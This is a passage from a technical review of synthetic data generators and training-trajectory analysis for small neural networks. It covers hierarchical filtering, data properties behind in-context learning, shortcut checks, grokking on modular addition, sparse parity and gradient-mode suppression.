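The order of a Markov chain is the number of preceding symbols that affect the next one. It is a natural property to vary, but raising it also makes each context rarer. With ten symbols, a chain of order 1 has 10 contexts and a chain of order 2 has 100, so each context appears about a tenth as often in the same amount of data. Xie and colleagues used synthetic documents drawn from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which belong to the same family as Markov chains.

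A probabilistic context-free grammar rewrites symbols by rules, each with its own probability, until only words are left. "Sentence" might become "noun phrase, verb phrase" and end up as "the dog sleeps" or "the dog that the cat saw sleeps". The strings of a's and b's above come from a very small grammar of this kind, and the series *Physics of Language Models* trains transformers on larger ones. A string can have several derivations, so exact prediction requires adding up the probabilities of all of them, which dynamic programming does efficiently.

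Tree-structured models are grammars whose derivations all have the same shape. If every symbol produces two others for a fixed number of rounds, every sequence has the same length. For example, A might become BD and then CCAB. In one version, the Random Hierarchy Model, each level has its own rules and all the permitted pairs are equally likely.

In-context regression uses numbers instead of symbols. The generator picks a rule such as $y=3x$ and writes the pairs (1, 3) and (−2, −6), followed by 0.5, for which the network should answer 1.5. Each sequence gets a newly drawn rule. Garg and colleagues trained transformers on several classes of functions in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). On linear functions with mostly zero coefficients, the network did better than least squares and nearly matched Lasso, a regression method that favours zero coefficients, so least squares alone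 would have been a poor reference. The number of coefficients is a natural control parameter, but changing it also changes how many examples a learner needs, because determining a linear rule generally takes as many noise-free pairs as the rule has coefficients. Another control parameter is task diversity, the number of distinct rules from which the generator chooses.

### Hierarchical filtering

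In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (2024), Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues built a tree-structured generator with one parameter that removes long-range correlations level by level. They call this hierarchical filtering.

The unfiltered generator starts with one of four symbols, called the root. It replaces the root with a pair of symbols, replaces each of those with a pair, and stops after four rounds with 16 symbols. A table $M_{abc}$ gives the probability that parent $a$ produces the pair $(b,c)$, and each pair can come from only one parent. Someone who knows the table can therefore work backwards from the final symbols to the root. If CC can only come from B, AB only from D, and BD only from A, the sequence CCAB must have the root A.

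The filtering parameter $k$ runs from 0 to 4. For $k$ above 0, the generator draws each of the $2^k$ symbols at level $k$ separately, using only the root, and then continues as usual. Each symbol keeps the probabilities that it would have had in the full tree. To find them, the researchers sum over the sibling at each branch,

$$M^L_{ab}=\sum_c M_{abc},\qquad M^R_{ac}=\sum_b M_{abc},$$

and multiply the matrices along the path. For a symbol reached by going left and then right, the probability of $b$ given root $a$ is $(M^LM^R)_{ab}$. With $k=2$, the result is four blocks of four symbols, and the blocks are related only through the root. With $k=4$, all 16 symbols are independent once the root is fixed.

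Filtering leaves the length, the vocabulary and the frequency of every symbol at every position unchanged, but it can't preserve the entropy. For given frequencies, entropy is highest when the symbols are independent, so sequences with a given root become less predictable as $k$ rises. The 16 symbols determine the root at $k=0$, but at higher $k$ even the best possible predictor sometimes gets it wrong.

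Belief propagation calculates the best prediction at every $k$. It works upwards from the visible symbols. If the evidence below gives weight $u_b$ to the left child being $b$ and $v_c$ to the right child being $c$, the weight for parent $a$ is $\sum_{b,c}M_{abc}u_bv_c$. At the root of a filtered tree, the algorithm multiplies the contributions of the $2^k$ independent branches. A second pass downwards gives the probabilities for any masked symbol. Each $k$ therefore has its own exact reference predictor, $\mathrm{BP}_k$, and comparing a network with these predictors partway through training can show which correlations it has learned.

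Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to name the root or to fill in a masked symbol. With enough data, the networks approached the best possible accuracy. In a more demanding test, the researchers used different values of $k$ for training and testing. A network trained to name the root at $k=0$ and tested on filtered data had the same accuracy as $\mathrm{BP}_0$, which wrongly assumes the full tree. Networks trained on filtered data and tested on the full tree also matched the reference for their training data. Many rules might reach the best accuracy on familiar data, but far fewer would also lose as much accuracy as the reference does when the data change. The networks' full predicted probabilities also agreed closely with the reference's, though with more scatter on sequences of uniformly random symbols.

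The amount of training data remains a possible confound. The networks needed more examples to reach the best accuracy at intermediate $k$ than at $k=0$, where the training labels coincide with the exact probabilities. For one comparison, the researchers used $2^{17}$ examples at $k=0$ and $2^{20}$ at higher $k$. If they had used $2^{17}$ throughout, the effect of undertraining could have been mistaken for an effect of filtering. The control also depends on a fixed tree shape, which natural sentences lack, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues concede that standard grammars may model language better.

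### Which properties of data lead to in-context learning?

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, investigated why language models learn in context although nobody explicitly trains them to. They suspected that the statistics of text were responsible, so they varied similar statistics in an artificial task. The network sees eight handwritten characters with their labels, then a ninth character, the query, whose label it must predict. The images come from Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters, so only the arrangement of the sequences is synthetic. In the basic version, each character keeps its label throughout training. The network can therefore store the labels in its weights, which Chan and colleagues call in-weights learning, or it can find the label in the context when the query's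 character also appears there.

In a bursty sequence, the query's character appears three times in the context. Text is similarly bursty, since a name that appears once on a page is likely to appear again. The test for in-context learning used two new characters with the arbitrary labels 0 and 1, so guessing gave 50% accuracy. The test for in-weights learning left the query's character out of the context.

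| Change to the training data | In-context learning | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| More bursty sequences | Increases | Fewer sequences require memorised labels |
| 1,600 characters instead of 100 | Increases | Each character appears one-sixteenth as often |
| 12,800 characters, made by rotating and flipping images | Increases | Symmetrical characters get more than one label |
| Several possible labels per character | Increases | Memory alone no longer determines the answer |
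| More variation among images of a character | Tends to increase | Both memorising and looking up become harder |

In-weights learning usually declined as in-context learning increased. A single network could do both when the character frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the $x$th most common character is proportional to $1/x^\alpha$. The best value was $\alpha=1$, which is roughly the value for words in natural languages. At that value, the ten most common of the 12,800 characters account for about 29% of occurrences. The network memorised the labels of the common characters but never those of the rare ones, and it could still look up the labels of new characters.

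Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced the main effects in a minimal attention-only network. Researchers disagree more about the causes. Chan and colleagues found that memorising was slower with 1,600 characters even after the same number of exposures to each, so frequency doesn't fully explain why having many characters affects memorisation. But the number of characters may matter only because it makes memorising harder. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, found no in-context learning with 200 characters until they replaced the query's label with a random one in 20% of sequences. They attribute the change to harder memorisation. But in bursty sequences they gave the matching characters in the context the same new label, so the network could solve those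 sequences only by looking up the answer. Their experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of harder memorisation from that of directly rewarding use of the context.

Burstiness is also a combination of properties. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) points out that it raises both how often a pair recurs and how reliably the second item follows the first. Bratulić and colleagues consider exact copies more important than burstiness. On three sets of photographs, burstiness alone produced no in-context learning, but copies of the query image itself in the context did. On Omniglot, a single copy was enough, so they conclude that burstiness is not essential.

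This disagreement is partly about terminology, since even one copy puts the query's class in the context. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, trained 13 architectures on the Omniglot task, and none learned in context when all the sequences were non-bursty. *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (2023) reports a similar result from a comparison on video and text. Models trained with randomly chosen examples improved with up to four examples in the context but not beyond. In-context learning seems to require some recurrence in the training sequences, but not as many as three appearances of a class.

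The benefit of exact copies is probably compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that variation helps. When they used a single image per character, every bursty context contained exact copies, yet in-context learning was weaker. This was probably because the same image appeared in every sequence with that character, which made its label very easy to memorise. Bratulić and colleagues repeated an image within a sequence but varied the images between sequences, so the label became easier to look up but stayed hard to memorise.

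Chan and colleagues also reported that recurrent networks never rose above chance at in-context learning, despite a search over training settings. Lee and colleagues got all three of their recurrent architectures to learn in context on the same kind of task, though they attribute this to luck in their own search, because these networks failed on average. LSTMs had also learned in context on Xie and colleagues' synthetic documents. Chan and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that recurrent networks have difficulty learning in context, but it doesn't show that they can't.

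The length of training also matters. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning often appears and later gives way to in-weights learning while the loss keeps falling. A comparison of two datasets could therefore come out differently at different checkpoints. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in-context learning persists when the query image matches one in the context, which fits Bratulić and colleagues' finding that copies make it more stable. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that contrast among the examples in a context also has an influence, separate from that of burstiness. Without contrast, a model may copy labels from the context indiscriminately.

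### Does the author of a generator know what the task requires?

Chan and colleagues foresaw that the network could answer with the most common label in a bursty sequence, so they made a second character appear three times as well. Researchers don't always see such shortcuts in advance.

Quirke, Neo and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, generated data for studying how networks translate requests into SQL, a language for database queries. For each example, a program creates a table with 2 to 12 columns, writes a query and phrases the request using one of 50 templates. The input might be "show me the type and date from the orders table" and a schema listing the table's columns. The correct output is "SELECT type, date FROM orders". They fine-tuned three existing language models on these data, the smallest with 33 million weights.

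Quirke and colleagues used different names in the request and the schema to find out which part of the input the smallest model used. The model took the table name from the schema but copied the column names from the request, which had worked in training because the column names were the same in both places. Models also relied on line breaks, which the researchers had added for readability, and did poorly on queries with different formatting. The researchers removed the line breaks and added a version with synonyms, in which a request might use "earnings" for a column called "salary".

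They present these discoveries as a benefit of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. But the test that exposed the copying only changes the input and checks the output, so it requires no access to the model's internals. The repair may be incomplete, since the program replaces only half of the column names. And if "earnings" always stands for "salary", a model can memorise the translation and still ignore the schema. A request for earnings from a table whose only matching column is "wages" would test this.

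*TinySQL*'s three levels of difficulty differ in query length as well as in the operations used, so they are not a strictly controlled comparison. Basic queries average 12.9 tokens, queries with sorting 26.5, and queries with functions such as sums and counts 41.8. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 98.8% on basic queries to 97.6% with sorting and 94.3% with functions, but the longer queries alone might account for the decline.

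Whoever designs a generator knows the right answer to every input and can often calculate the best possible prediction, but may not know which computation the task requires, because different rules can give the same answers on every input the generator is likely to produce. A network may therefore learn a different rule from the one intended, as in LEGO, where networks could count minus signs instead of following the chain. Hierarchical filtering shows that even a carefully designed task can require less than it appears to. On the full tree, as Garnier-Brun and colleagues note, a network can always name the root correctly without having learned the exact calculation, because it only has to rank the right answer first. On filtered data, where the evidence is ambiguous, it has to weigh that evidence accurately to reach the best accuracy. To show that a task requires a particular computation,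 researchers need either a proof that no simpler rule scores as well or a test on which the rules give different answers.

### Checks against shortcuts

The easiest check is to score simple rules before training a network. Useful rules are to predict from token frequencies alone, to give the most common label, and to copy from the request. If one of them scores close to the best possible, a network's high score is little evidence of what it learned. In Chan and colleagues' bursty sequences, the second character makes two labels equally common, so choosing the most common label is right only half the time. Without that character, the rule would always be right. For the hierarchical task, $\mathrm{BP}_4$ is a good baseline because it ignores all correlations among the symbols except those due to the root.

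To distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut, the test data need combinations that never occurred in training and for which the two give different answers. A random split into training and test data is not enough. *TinySQL*'s training and test sets had no examples in common, but the same program generated both, so the shortcuts worked equally well on both. Examples in which the request and the schema don't match can show which of them the model uses. It would be unfair to count either choice as an error, because the training data never specify what a model should do in that case.

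Relabelling means swapping arbitrary names while leaving the structure intact. For a network with random starting weights, a single fixed relabelling shows how much results vary for other reasons, as in Dalal and colleagues' rotation task. For a network that has already learned from text, swapping meaningful labels can show whether it uses the examples. Lee and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and gave them examples such as a girl who eats ice cream and is happy. The models' accuracy improved a little with more examples. When the researchers swapped "happy" and "sad" in all the examples, most architectures failed, apparently because they relied on the words' usual meanings.

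Shuffling the labels within a context or the order of the symbols destroys a relationship in the data but keeps the token frequencies. If accuracy does not drop, the network was not using that relationship. Shuffling also changes the lowest possible loss, so the researcher must recalculate it.

A second generator that lacks only the property of interest allows a more precise comparison. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, built such a pair to test whether hierarchy in the data causes certain mechanisms to form in transformers. Their hierarchical generator draws a hidden theme for each sequence and, depending on the theme, a hidden topic for each segment. Most tokens in a segment depend only on its topic, while the last depends on both topic and theme. The control generator has no theme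 and averages the last token's probabilities over all themes. The researchers acknowledge that this changes the best prediction of the last token.

According to the paper's formula, however, the average weights each theme by its overall frequency, not by how often it accompanies the given topic. Suppose two themes are equally common but a certain topic comes from the first theme 90% of the time. In the hierarchical data, this topic is strong evidence for the first theme and therefore for the tokens that theme makes more likely. The control data weight the two themes equally, so the topic provides no such evidence. A network can then predict the last token better in the hierarchical data without comparing any segments, even though the control was meant to isolate the benefit of comparing them. Weighting the themes 90 to 10 for this topic would fix this.

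Finally, a result should hold for several instances of the generator as well as several seeds of the network. Garnier-Brun and colleagues took their main results from one randomly drawn table $M$ and repeated the root task with others. The tables differed clearly in difficulty, but the transformers behaved much the same. Rohweder and colleagues discard an instance if earlier segments reduce even a perfect predictor's uncertainty about the last token by less than 0.08 nats. This is sensible because a network would gain almost nothing from comparing segments in such an instance, but it limits their results to generators in which the theme matters noticeably.

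## Following a network through training

Two networks can finish training with the same score even though one improved steadily and the other did not improve for most of the run and then suddenly mastered the task. To tell them apart, researchers compare checkpoints. A network's learning trajectory is the sequence of its measured behaviours and internal states over its checkpoints.

### What to record and how often

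Researchers can save hundreds of copies of a small network during training because each copy takes up little storage. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) trained a transformer with 13,472 weights for 10,000 updates and saved it every 10 updates. At four bytes per weight, the copies take up about 54 megabytes in total. Honarvar also analysed 51 published checkpoints of Pythia-70M, a small public language model. These span 143,000 updates and are nearly 3,000 updates apart on average, so a change that begins and ends within a few hundred updates can fall between two of them.

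Regularly spaced measurements can also mislead. If the loss alternates between two values from one update to the next, recording it every hundredth update gives the same value each time, and the loss looks flat.

Average loss hides much of what a network has learned, so it helps to break the loss down by position. In the urn task with a uniform mixture, a network that ignores the balls and always predicts 50% red has a loss of 1 bit at every position. The best predictor also has a loss of 1 bit on the first ball, but its expected loss is 0.918 bits on the second and approaches 0.721 bits as more balls are drawn. The difference between early and late positions shows how much the network learns in context. Breaking results down by example type is just as useful. Chan and colleagues could separate memorised labels from labels looked up in the context only because they had a different kind of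 test sequence for each.

Researchers also need to train networks with several random seeds, but averaging the results can be misleading. If 100 networks each master a task suddenly but at different times, their average accuracy rises gradually. Plotting each network's curve avoids this problem. It also helps to vary the starting weights and the order of the data separately. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* and found that the time a network needed depended heavily on its starting weights and much less on which examples it saw.

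### Jumps in the score and jumps in the network

Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer, and the score counts only answers with all ten tokens correct. If a network gets each token right independently with probability $p$, its score is $p^{10}$. The score is 0.1% when $p$ is 0.5, 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9, 60% at 0.95 and 90% at 0.99. If $p$ rises steadily during training, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

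Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that scores like this one make many abilities of large language models seem to appear suddenly. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that some abilities still appear suddenly under continuous scores, once a model's loss falls below a certain level. Both papers compare models of different sizes or losses, but the arithmetic also applies to a single network during training. A jump came from the score if it disappears when the same checkpoints are rescored with a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer.

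If the jump remains, the network's outputs did change quickly, but its weights may have been changing gradually for a long time. A progress measure is a quantity that changes steadily during training while accuracy looks flat. Barak and colleagues define it as a number computable from the state of training that predicts how long the network will take to succeed. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, also want a causal link between the measure and the later jump. This is a much stronger condition, because many things change steadily during training without contributing to what the network eventually learns.

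### Deep linear networks

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived plateaus and jumps mathematically for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. Such a network multiplies the input by one weight matrix and then by another. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but it would train differently, because in the two-layer network the effect of each weight depends on weights in the other layer.

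A singular value decomposition splits the relationship between inputs and desired outputs into separate components. Each component links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, with a strength $s$. Let $a$ be the network's weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer and $b$ its weight from there to the output pattern. The network has learned the component when $ab=s$. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

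$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a(s-ab),$$

where the learning rate sets the time unit $\tau$. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so both barely move while they are small. If they start out equal, their product $u=ab$ follows an S-shaped curve from its starting value $u_0$:

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u),\qquad u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0}.$$

Suppose two components have strengths 4 and 1, and both start at $u_0=0.001$. The stronger one is half learned at $1.04\tau$, when the weaker one has reached only 0.8% of its final value. The weaker one is half learned at $3.45\tau$. The stronger component takes $0.55\tau$ to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value, and the weaker one takes exactly four times as long.

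The total squared error starts at about 17 and drops to about 1 as the network learns the stronger component. Between $1.5\tau$ and $2\tau$ it falls only from 0.97 to 0.90, which looks like a plateau, but the weaker component's value, $u$, grows from 0.020 to 0.052, so $u$ is a progress measure. With a single layer of weights, the equation would be $\tau\,dw/dt=s-w$, and both components would be half learned after $0.69\tau$, with no plateau.

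The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a very small learning rate, and starting weights arranged so that the components do not interfere with each other. Saxe and colleagues found that it was still a good approximation in simulations that started from small random weights. It also fitted a network with a nonlinear hidden layer reasonably well, though they caution that this probably depends on the problem. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, still treat this result as foundational. They cite later work in which smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier updates and a penalty on large weights all strengthened the tendency to learn strong components first. For networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, they report many solved special cases but no general theory.

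### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity task, each input is a list of $n$ random signs, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to learn which $k$ signs determine the label. With $n=50$ and $k=3$, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a triple with only two of the three correct positions predicts the label no better than chance. For example, if the label is $x_3x_{17}x_{41}$, the product $x_3x_{17}x_{40}$ matches it exactly half the time.

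Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this task, from single neurons to transformers, with new examples at every update. Most stayed at chance accuracy for a long time and then improved rapidly. The loss followed the same pattern, so the jump was not caused by the choice of accuracy as the measure.

Two results suggest that training does not find the right signs by random search. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but in a million runs no network finished much sooner than usual. If each neuron searched on its own, wider networks would also finish proportionally sooner, but beyond a certain width they did not get any faster.

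Their alternative explanation is that the gradient favours the relevant signs from the outset. Suppose a single neuron's weights all start at 1, and it outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient pushes weight $i$ by the average of $y\,x_i$ over all inputs, where $y$ is the label and inputs without a positive sum count as zero. The product $y\,x_i$ contains $k-1$ signs if $x_i$ is one of the relevant signs, because $x_i^2=1$ cancels it out of the label, and $k+1$ signs otherwise. The product with fewer signs is more strongly correlated with whether the sum is positive, at least for the odd $n$ and even $k$ that their main theorem covers.

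For $n=51$ and $k=2$, the average push is 0.056 on each relevant weight and 0.001, in the opposite direction, on each of the others. A single example pushes a weight by +1, −1 or 0, so it takes about 160 examples for the signal to match the noise. For $k=4$, the average push on a relevant weight is only 0.0011, and it takes about 380,000 examples. A researcher who looks only at accuracy sees no progress during this time, although the relevant weights are separating from the others on average.

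Barak and colleagues tracked the hidden progress by recording the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This measure grew steadily during the plateau and distinguished networks learning the parity from those trained on noise. It is easy to compute and doesn't require knowing the right signs. But it only shows that some weight has moved a long way, so the comparison with noise is essential.

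Progress was not hidden in two of the configurations, which used wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the power $k$. There, the error fell from the beginning. The main theorem requires particular starting weights and very large batches, but the experiments also succeeded with other random starting weights and with one example per update.

### Modular addition

A network trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples can memorise them long before it can answer new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking" in *Grokking* (2022). They found it on small algorithmic tasks and reported that smaller training sets required more training. *Omnigrok* (2022) also found it on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was usually weaker and the training set-up somewhat unusual.

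Nanda and colleagues studied addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and wrap around, so that $100+50=37$. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using all of these training pairs at every update, and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update unless the gradient counteracts the shrinkage. The network soon got every training pair right but needed about 10,000 updates to do well on the test pairs.

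The trained network places each number on a circle, or rather on several circles. For a frequency $k$, it represents $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$. After 113 steps, the angle has gone around the circle a whole number of times, which takes care of the wrapping. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles for $a$ and $b$, the network then combines the two inputs by the identities

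$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,\qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The network scores each possible answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma$, by $\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$. To get this cosine, it multiplies $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ by $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin(\alpha+\beta)$ by $\sin\gamma$, then adds the two products. The angle $\alpha+\beta-\gamma$ equals $w_k(a+b-c)$, which is a multiple of a full turn when $c$ is the right answer, so the right answer scores highest. For $100+50$ and $c=37$, $a+b-c=113$, and the cosine is 1. With frequency 14 alone, however, the wrong answers 29 and 45 score 0.998. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its weights on them differ somewhat, but if they were equal, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.59. Researchers have since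 looked for similar circular representations in large language models.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's output scores, which they wrote as a sum of waves over $a$ and $b$. Keeping only the waves at the five key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the other waves had only been adding noise. Removing any one of the key frequencies increased the loss significantly.

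They then turned these two tests into progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the waves that the algorithm uses at the five frequencies (and a constant) remain in its output. It falls as the algorithm becomes able to do the task alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm for answers it had memorised.

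| Phase | Updates | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The algorithm therefore forms while the test loss is still high. Test loss falls later, as weight decay removes the memorised answers, which need larger weights and interfere with predictions on new pairs. The networks did not generalise without weight decay or another form of regularisation. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and training and test loss fell together.

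The test loss also changed abruptly, so the jump in test performance was not an artefact of the score. Not all the internal measures changed gradually, however. The weights became concentrated on a few frequencies quite sharply during cleanup, and the curve of restricted loss bent when the test loss began to fall. The network's parts seem to change at different rates, and "gradual" describes the formation of the algorithm better than it describes the removal of the memorised answers.

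Researchers can calculate restricted loss only after the network has finished learning, because only the finished network shows which frequencies matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a review of interpretability research, describes this as typical of progress measures, since researchers work out the final mechanism and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when the jump will come.

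### Learning at a constant loss

In more recent work on modular addition, *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) uses a measure that depends only on the task and doesn't require a finished network. The measure, called the Fourier fraction, is the share of variation in the hidden neurons' activations, taken over every pair, that depends on the sum $a+b$ alone. A researcher could follow it during training because it doesn't require a list of key frequencies. The researcher must know in advance that the sum is what matters, which is easy in a synthetic task.

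Researchers also repeatedly fit a new output layer to the network's current hidden activations, using only the training pairs, and test it on the held-out pairs. The new layer never becomes part of the network. If it does well when the network does badly, the hidden neurons already contain the information, but the network's own output layer is not yet using it.

In one experiment they trained 20 networks to add modulo 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window chosen before the runs. Every network got all its training pairs right throughout, and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. The fitted output layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did. For comparison, even an ideal network of a closely related type would reach a Fourier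 fraction of only 0.4, because its neurons also respond to other combinations of the inputs, such as $a-b$.

The training loss in these runs was flat but well above zero. A network can get every answer right with little confidence. If it gives the right answer a probability of 3.5% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 30 answers, its accuracy is 100%, but its loss is 3.35 nats, hardly better than the 3.43 for guessing. Accuracy depends only on which answer the network ranks first, while loss also depends on its confidence. Neither measure directly shows what the hidden neurons have learned. In a one-block transformer, the training loss rose while accuracy on new pairs approached 100%.

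These results depend on an unusual training method. Apart from weight decay, each update moves the weights by a fixed distance however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that a network can learn at a nearly constant loss from specially constructed starting weights, but their theorems don't explain why this also happens from random ones. The paper also lists competing explanations of grokking, including slow shrinkage of the weights, competition between memorising and more efficient circuits, and a late shift from nearly fixed features to changing ones. Nanda and colleagues' three phases describe one training run in detail, but it remains unsettled which of these processes generally causes the delay.

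### From broad categories to narrow ones

When a task has several regularities, a trajectory can show the order in which a network learns them. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott built a grammar with three levels for *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (2026). Every sentence contains a word from each of four categories in the order M, N, P, Q. N, P and Q each have two halves, and a word from the first half of N must be followed by words from the first halves of P and Q. Each half of P and Q splits again into two groups, and the group of the P word determines the group of the Q word. A meaningless extra word at the start or end of each sentence prevents the network from relying on absolute positions.

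Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott trained 100 very small transformers with different seeds and saved each one every 1,000 updates. At each checkpoint, the networks predicted the Q word in sentences that were not in the training data. The researchers added up the probability that a network gave to all 40 Q words, to the 20 in the correct half, and to the 10 in the correct group. On average, the total for all Q words approached 1 early in training, the total for the correct half later, and the total for the correct group last. The order was the same in six versions of the grammar that arranged M, N and P differently, with 10 networks each. In a separate run of one network, clusters of word vectors appeared for the broad categories by update 24,000, for the halves by 69,000, and for the groups by 134,000.

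Part of this order follows from the measure. The 10 correct words are among the 20, and the 20 are among the 40, so the narrow total can never exceed the broad one, and no network could appear to learn the narrow group first. But the three totals could have risen together, as they would in a network that never gave probability to a Q word from the wrong group, so the evidence for the order is the gaps between them. After 15,000 updates, one network's 40 most likely words were all Q words, but they included words from the wrong groups as well as the right ones, although it had never seen such combinations in training. A better measure would be the narrow total divided by the broad one, which starts at about a quarter and can rise early or late.

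Wang and colleagues conclude that transformers learn the most abstract patterns first. The order could also arise because broader distinctions in this grammar reduce the loss more. Knowing that the next word is a Q word, rather than any of the 170 words, reduces the loss by about 2.1 bits. Narrowing it down to the correct half removes 1 more bit, and so does narrowing the half down to the group, but the halves also help to predict the P word, whereas the groups help only with the Q word. A network that learned the strongest regularities first, as a deep linear network does, would therefore follow the same order. Adding several words after Q that depend only on the narrow group could separate the two explanations, because the narrowest distinction would then reduce the loss more than the middle one.

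This matters for their claim about natural language. They say they are certain that language models can't begin by learning to assemble fragments into words, because such patterns are too local. But when a fragment is nearly always followed by the same other fragment, the pattern is strong as well as local, and the grammar contains no such pattern. Models may also learn natural text in many small steps that an average loss hides.

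### Does learning need the directions it took?

Progress measures usually show that something changed before a jump in performance. Honarvar tested whether the jump depended on that change by preventing it and training the network again.

The method first calculates how much every weight changed between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. A singular value decomposition of all these changes finds modes, which are directions in which many weights move together in fixed proportions. Each recorded change is a sum of movements along the modes. Honarvar then estimates how much each mode changed the network's outputs and ranks the modes by this effect. This ranking can differ from a ranking by how far the weights moved along each mode, because a large movement may hardly affect the outputs.

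The task for the suppression test was a form of copying from context. In a sequence such as C, A, D, B, A, the network has to answer D, the symbol that followed A the first time. The network trained on 864 of the 1,080 possible sequences. Honarvar found the leading modes of this run, then restarted training from the same initial weights. In the second run, he removed those modes from every gradient so that the weights could not move in those directions.

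One control blocked modes that had moved the weights by a similar amount but affected the outputs less. The other blocked scrambled versions of the leading modes, with the same sizes but assigned to different weights in each block of the network. The table gives accuracy on the remaining 216 sequences after 7,000 updates, averaged over five seeds. Without suppression, accuracy was 95.7%.

| Number of modes blocked | Leading modes | Similar movement, smaller effect | Scrambled modes |
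|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.8% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 86.1% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 38.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

Blocking a single direction out of 13,472 prevented most of the learning. Guessing at random among the visible symbols other than A would be right a third of the time, so the suppressed networks had learned little or nothing about which symbol followed A. The scrambled control shows that blocking an arbitrary direction of the same size does not harm learning.

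The comparison between modes that moved the weights by similar amounts is less secure. Honarvar matched each leading mode with the closest mode outside the top five, so if a leading mode moved the weights further than any of those, its match was smaller. Accuracy also didn't decline consistently as more modes were blocked, and it varied a lot between seeds. The suppressed networks were still improving when training stopped. With three modes blocked, accuracy rose from 21.5% to 35.6% over the last 3,000 updates. The experiment shows that these networks needed the blocked directions to learn at the normal speed, but they might have learned the task without them given more time.

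Honarvar also checked whether a few modes could reproduce the changes in a network's outputs. For Pythia-70M, 20 of the 50 modes accounted for about 97% of the variation in the changes to its output scores on new text. Yet the reconstruction and the real model had different most likely next tokens in all 128 test contexts. The 97% figure reflects the scores of all 50,304 possible tokens, whereas the most likely token depends only on which score is highest. Part of the mismatch came from the numerical approximation, but even with a more accurate calculation and 80 of 100 modes, the reconstruction matched the model's most likely token in only 64% of contexts.

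Like restricted loss, the modes come from a single completed run. Honarvar has not tested whether networks with different starting weights share the same modes or use them in the same order. Finding the modes early in training and then blocking them would be a stronger test, because the prediction would be made before the learning it is meant to explain.

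## How data variety and training time decide which strategy a network uses

Honarvar's networks all trained on the same copying task. If the researcher also varies the number of tasks used to generate the training data, networks can learn different strategies, and a single network can switch strategies partway through training.

Suppose every training sequence comes from one of two urns, one 90% red and the other 10% red. The memorizing predictor is the Bayes-optimal predictor whose prior includes only the tasks seen in training, which here are the two urns. After two reds in a row, it gives the 90% urn a probability of $0.81/(0.81+0.01)=0.988$, and gives red a probability of 0.89 on the next draw. The generalizing predictor's prior is the full distribution that the training tasks were drawn from. If that distribution is uniform over the fraction of red, this predictor gives red a probability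 of 3/4 after the same two draws.

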